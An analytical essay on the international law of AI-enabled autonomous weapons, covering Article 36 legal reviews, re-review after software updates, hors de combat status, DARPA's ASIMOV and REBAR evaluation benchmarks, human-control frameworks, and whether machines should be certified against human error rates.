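Article 36 requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". When states negotiated the Protocol, some wanted an international body to do this. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025) explains that the idea did not win wide support, so each state reviews its own weapons.

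More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires them to review the legality of new weapons. But Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct these reviews. Others may conduct them without announcing it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) notes that Article 36 gives no concrete guidance on how to set up a review process.

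Israel and the United States are the only states outside the Protocol known to review their weapons. The United States does this as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it. Its directives call for an authorised attorney to conduct a legal review of every new or modified weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

A standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser can carry out a review under Article 36. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field reviewing an AI weapon would have the necessary technical knowledge or be able to reach experts who have it. Reviewers must understand how developers trained the system, the test results and the weapon's likely effects, though they need not be engineers. This is harder with neural networks, because developers cannot always explain why a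 network behaves as it does.

Reviewers of a drone that targets troop carriers would want to know which landscapes and vehicles were in the training data, how the error rates change with weather and traffic, and what the drone does when it detects something unfamiliar. The manufacturer often holds much of this information, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets can prevent a state from getting it. A state would do well to demand the test data before signing the purchase contract.

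Goussac and Liivoja hold that if a review finds the normal or expected use of a weapon unlawful, this should override any advice in favour of using it. A favourable review shows only that the state has found lawful uses for the weapon, not that any particular attack would be lawful. Buchan therefore thinks that reviews should also help commanders understand how to use complex weapons lawfully. For example, a review could approve the 98 per cent classifier for open desert where half the vehicles are military, but rule it out for a road where one in a thousand is. A commander who was told only that the weapon was "lawful" would not know about this restriction.

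### When an update needs a new review

Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because suppliers keep changing the software. A single review at purchase is therefore not enough, but a full review of every software patch would be impractical. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve.

One sensible test is whether a change could alter the conclusions of the last review. A new type of target, a new region or a retrained classifier could, unlike a new colour scheme for the operator's map. Retraining is especially awkward because a model that gets better at recognising vehicles in snow may get worse in sand, so testers would have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. Concept drift, such as an enemy's switch to civilian pick-ups, can also make the conclusions outdated without any change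 to the software.

A drone that keeps learning in the field may change without anyone submitting an update. Reviewers could require engineers to switch off learning before deployment, or they could approve limits on what the drone can learn if engineers can show that those limits hold.

### Soldiers who cannot fight back

Some legal categories depend on facts that a classifier may be unable to detect. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Umbrello and Wood, 2021) argues that whether someone is *hors de combat* depends on what both sides can do to each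 other.

In Umbrello and Wood's main example, tanks in the 1991 Gulf War come across Iraqi soldiers in the desert who have rifles but apparently no radio. The Iraqis have not surrendered, but they can't harm the tanks or anyone else, so Umbrello and Wood argue that the soldiers are out of the fight and the tank crews may not attack them. If the tanks are escorting infantry, the Iraqis become lawful targets, because they could shoot the infantry. Similarly, an autonomous drone flying to another target should spare a company of soldiers in the hills below, unless the drone is protecting troops whom that company could attack.

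If this is right, even a perfect image of the Iraqis would not be enough to determine their status, which also depends on who is with the tanks. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single set of targeting rules would suit every autonomous weapon, and that commanders must be able to change the rules as the situation changes.

The legal basis for their reading is weak. They rely on the ICRC's commentary, which describes a "defenceless" adversary as *hors de combat* even if he has not laid down his arms. They replace "defenceless" with "powerless", since otherwise many ordinary air strikes would be unlawful. But *Targeting people* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, summarises the rule more narrowly, as protecting people who are defenceless because they are unconscious, shipwrecked, wounded or sick. Healthy soldiers who are free to walk away with their rifles are not clearly in anyone's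 power, and the law generally allows attacks on soldiers who are outmatched or retreating.

Umbrello and Wood accept that people may reasonably disagree about the Iraqis. Wood has since moved away from the broad reading and, in the 2026 article, calls the commentary's position "arguably incorrect", because an enemy who is neither detained nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. A state could program its weapons to spare soldiers who pose no threat, but existing law probably does not require this.

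Context still matters on the narrower reading. The Protocol protects anyone who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat*, and Wood explains that this depends on what the attacker could reasonably know. A soldier clearing a trench may be able to see that a man is unconscious when a pilot overhead cannot. This gives states an odd incentive to use worse cameras, because their weapons would then be expected to recognise fewer people as *hors de combat*. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets should count against a state that saved money on cameras.

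Wood also derives a minimum requirement from the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Either an autonomous weapon must have some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, or commanders must use it in ways that keep it from attacking them, such as for single strikes after which it cannot attack the wounded.

Wood earlier objected to lethal machines on the grounds that a sufficiently capable one could disable soldiers, making it unnecessary, and so unlawful, to kill them. Article 35 does not clearly support this, because it bans unnecessary suffering but does not expressly require armies to disable or capture soldiers they could otherwise lawfully kill. Lawyers disagree about whether such a duty exists, and Umbrello and Wood claim only that there is "a potential case" that killing powerless soldiers would violate the principle of necessity. Article 57 requires attackers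 to choose the means that minimise harm, but only to civilians. The objection is therefore a better argument for adding a duty to disable or capture soldiers than for claiming that the law already contains one.

### Scoring ethical performance in a simulator

The ASIMOV programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, and the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month programme in two phases, so it should be near its end.

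DARPA's *ASIMOV* page calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme. This is different from adherence to the law, since a commander can intend an unlawful attack.

DARPA also funded a benchmark that Kitware, one of the seven contractors, helped to build. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks five principles, including "responsible" and "governable", down into 135 observable results, much like a values hierarchy but with pass marks. One result, for example, is whether a drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it.

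Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for equipment such as a mobile radar, using 215 versions of the scenario. The drone was good at telling military from civilian objects and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easier scenarios, and they conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. A developer who required only accurate classification would have passed this drone, so developers need to test separately whether a weapon recognises civilians and whether it holds back because of them.

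A drone's score can rise when it achieves fewer results. Each result has a difficulty rating, and the drone's score in a run is the lowest rating among the results it achieved, ignoring failures. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone achieves all three results and scores 30, then fails the easiest one in the next run and scores 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 66 per cent, but a buyer who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved.

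Diller and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator cannot test whether a physical kill switch works or how well the hardware resists tampering. They have also tested only one simple drone so far. Even a perfect score would not prove that a drone complies with the law, because the score measures how well the drone follows the rules its testers chose. A rule against marking targets near bystanders, for instance, is stricter than the law, which permits some attacks that endanger civilians.

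Researchers at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, have studied how to combine several ethical measures. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) assume that somebody has already found acceptable measures, which is probably the hardest part. They give more weight to measures that vary more in the simulations, so casualties count for less if they are high in every scenario. This may be reasonable for ranking plans, but it would be a dangerous way to decide whether any plan is lawful, since they could all cause excessive harm. They leave the final choice to a commander, who would need to see the unweighted casualty estimates.

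*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes assessing AI combat systems more broadly, with qualitative criteria that include the readiness of the data and the people involved. This could catch problems that tests on a simulated drone without a human operator cannot reveal.

### What each framework leaves to a person

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from justified trust in how the machine performs. They find both in the US directive. The frameworks for autonomous weapons combine the two in different ways, but all leave legal duties that a person must carry out.

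| Framework | What it specifies | What people can check | A legal duty that remains with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value sensitive design (Umbrello) | Values, norms and design requirements, with monitoring throughout the weapon's life | Whether the weapon meets the requirements, once somebody sets thresholds | Verify targets in the place of use |
| Value-based engineering (IEEE 7000) | A process, ranked values and a signed register | Whether the team followed the process and met its recorded thresholds | Review the weapon's legality, which following the process does not establish |
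| Legal rules in software (Arkin; Kwik and colleagues) | Constraints and formulas to apply before firing | Whether the software applies them correctly to given facts | Decide how much civilian harm would be excessive |
| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | A weapon that responds to human reasons, and a person who understands it and their own responsibility | Whether its behaviour changes when relevant facts change, and what that person knows | Order only lawful attacks |
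| Comprehensive human oversight (Verdiesen) | Supervision before, during and after use | Whether the institutions exist and the mission met its criteria | Investigate suspected violations |
| Levels of human control (Amoroso and Tamburrini) | The minimum human involvement for each type of weapon and setting | Whether the weapon can attack without it | Cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful |
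| Advance control directive (Devitt) | Conditions for a weapon that is out of contact | Whether its simulated and recorded behaviour stays within them | Judge before launch the attacks that nobody can stop later |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment, realistic tests and senior review | Test results and approvals, mainly by officials | Follow the law of war in each use |
| ICRC's proposed limits | Two prohibitions, and limits on targets, area, time and scale | Target profiles, timers and boundaries | Establish whether civilians are in the area |

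Many of these duties require time and information that the Patriot crews in 2003 did not have.

### Better than the soldiers it would replace

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply, as in the debate over proportionality, that no soldier or weapon is guaranteed to comply with the law. On this view, the fair test is whether an autonomous weapon does better than the people and weapons an army would otherwise use.

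Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, made a version of this argument in 2019. In 1994, two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board, and one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. Cummings wants any autonomous weapon used against moving or unexpected targets to be certified as significantly better than humans in similar circumstances. She thought computer vision was far from good enough at the time, but that armed forces would be obliged to use a system that passed certification.

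This is the best reply to critics who demand proof of compliance. It fits the law fairly well, since the duty to take precautions depends on what is feasible and requires attackers to compare the available means. But it replaces the demand for proof of compliance with a demand for a human error rate. An accident report cannot provide that rate, because it describes a failure in detail without recording how often pilots identified aircraft correctly or held fire.

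To compare the machine with soldiers, testers would have to give both the same scenes, with the sensors and time each would have in combat and a realistic share of lawful targets. They would also need to know the true status of every target and count both civilians wrongly attacked and lawful targets missed. If soldiers wrongly flagged 3 per cent of civilian vehicles and the machine 2 per cent, testers would have to show each of them about 3,800 civilian vehicles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need similar numbers for each landscape, and an enemy would meanwhile look for ways to fool the machine.

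A machine with a lower error rate than soldiers might still make more mistakes if the army uses it more. Among 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them lawful targets, the soldiers would wrongly flag about 29 civilian vehicles and the machine about 20. If the machine were cheap enough for the army to patrol twice as many roads, it would wrongly flag about 39. The army should also compare the machine with other realistic options, such as the same drone with a person approving each target.

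*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that reliability depends on the context and the user. A certificate would therefore have to state where the drone had outperformed soldiers, at which task and with which operators. Even if the drone had such a certificate, a commander who learned that the vehicle under attack was a bus full of civilians would still have to stop the attack if possible.
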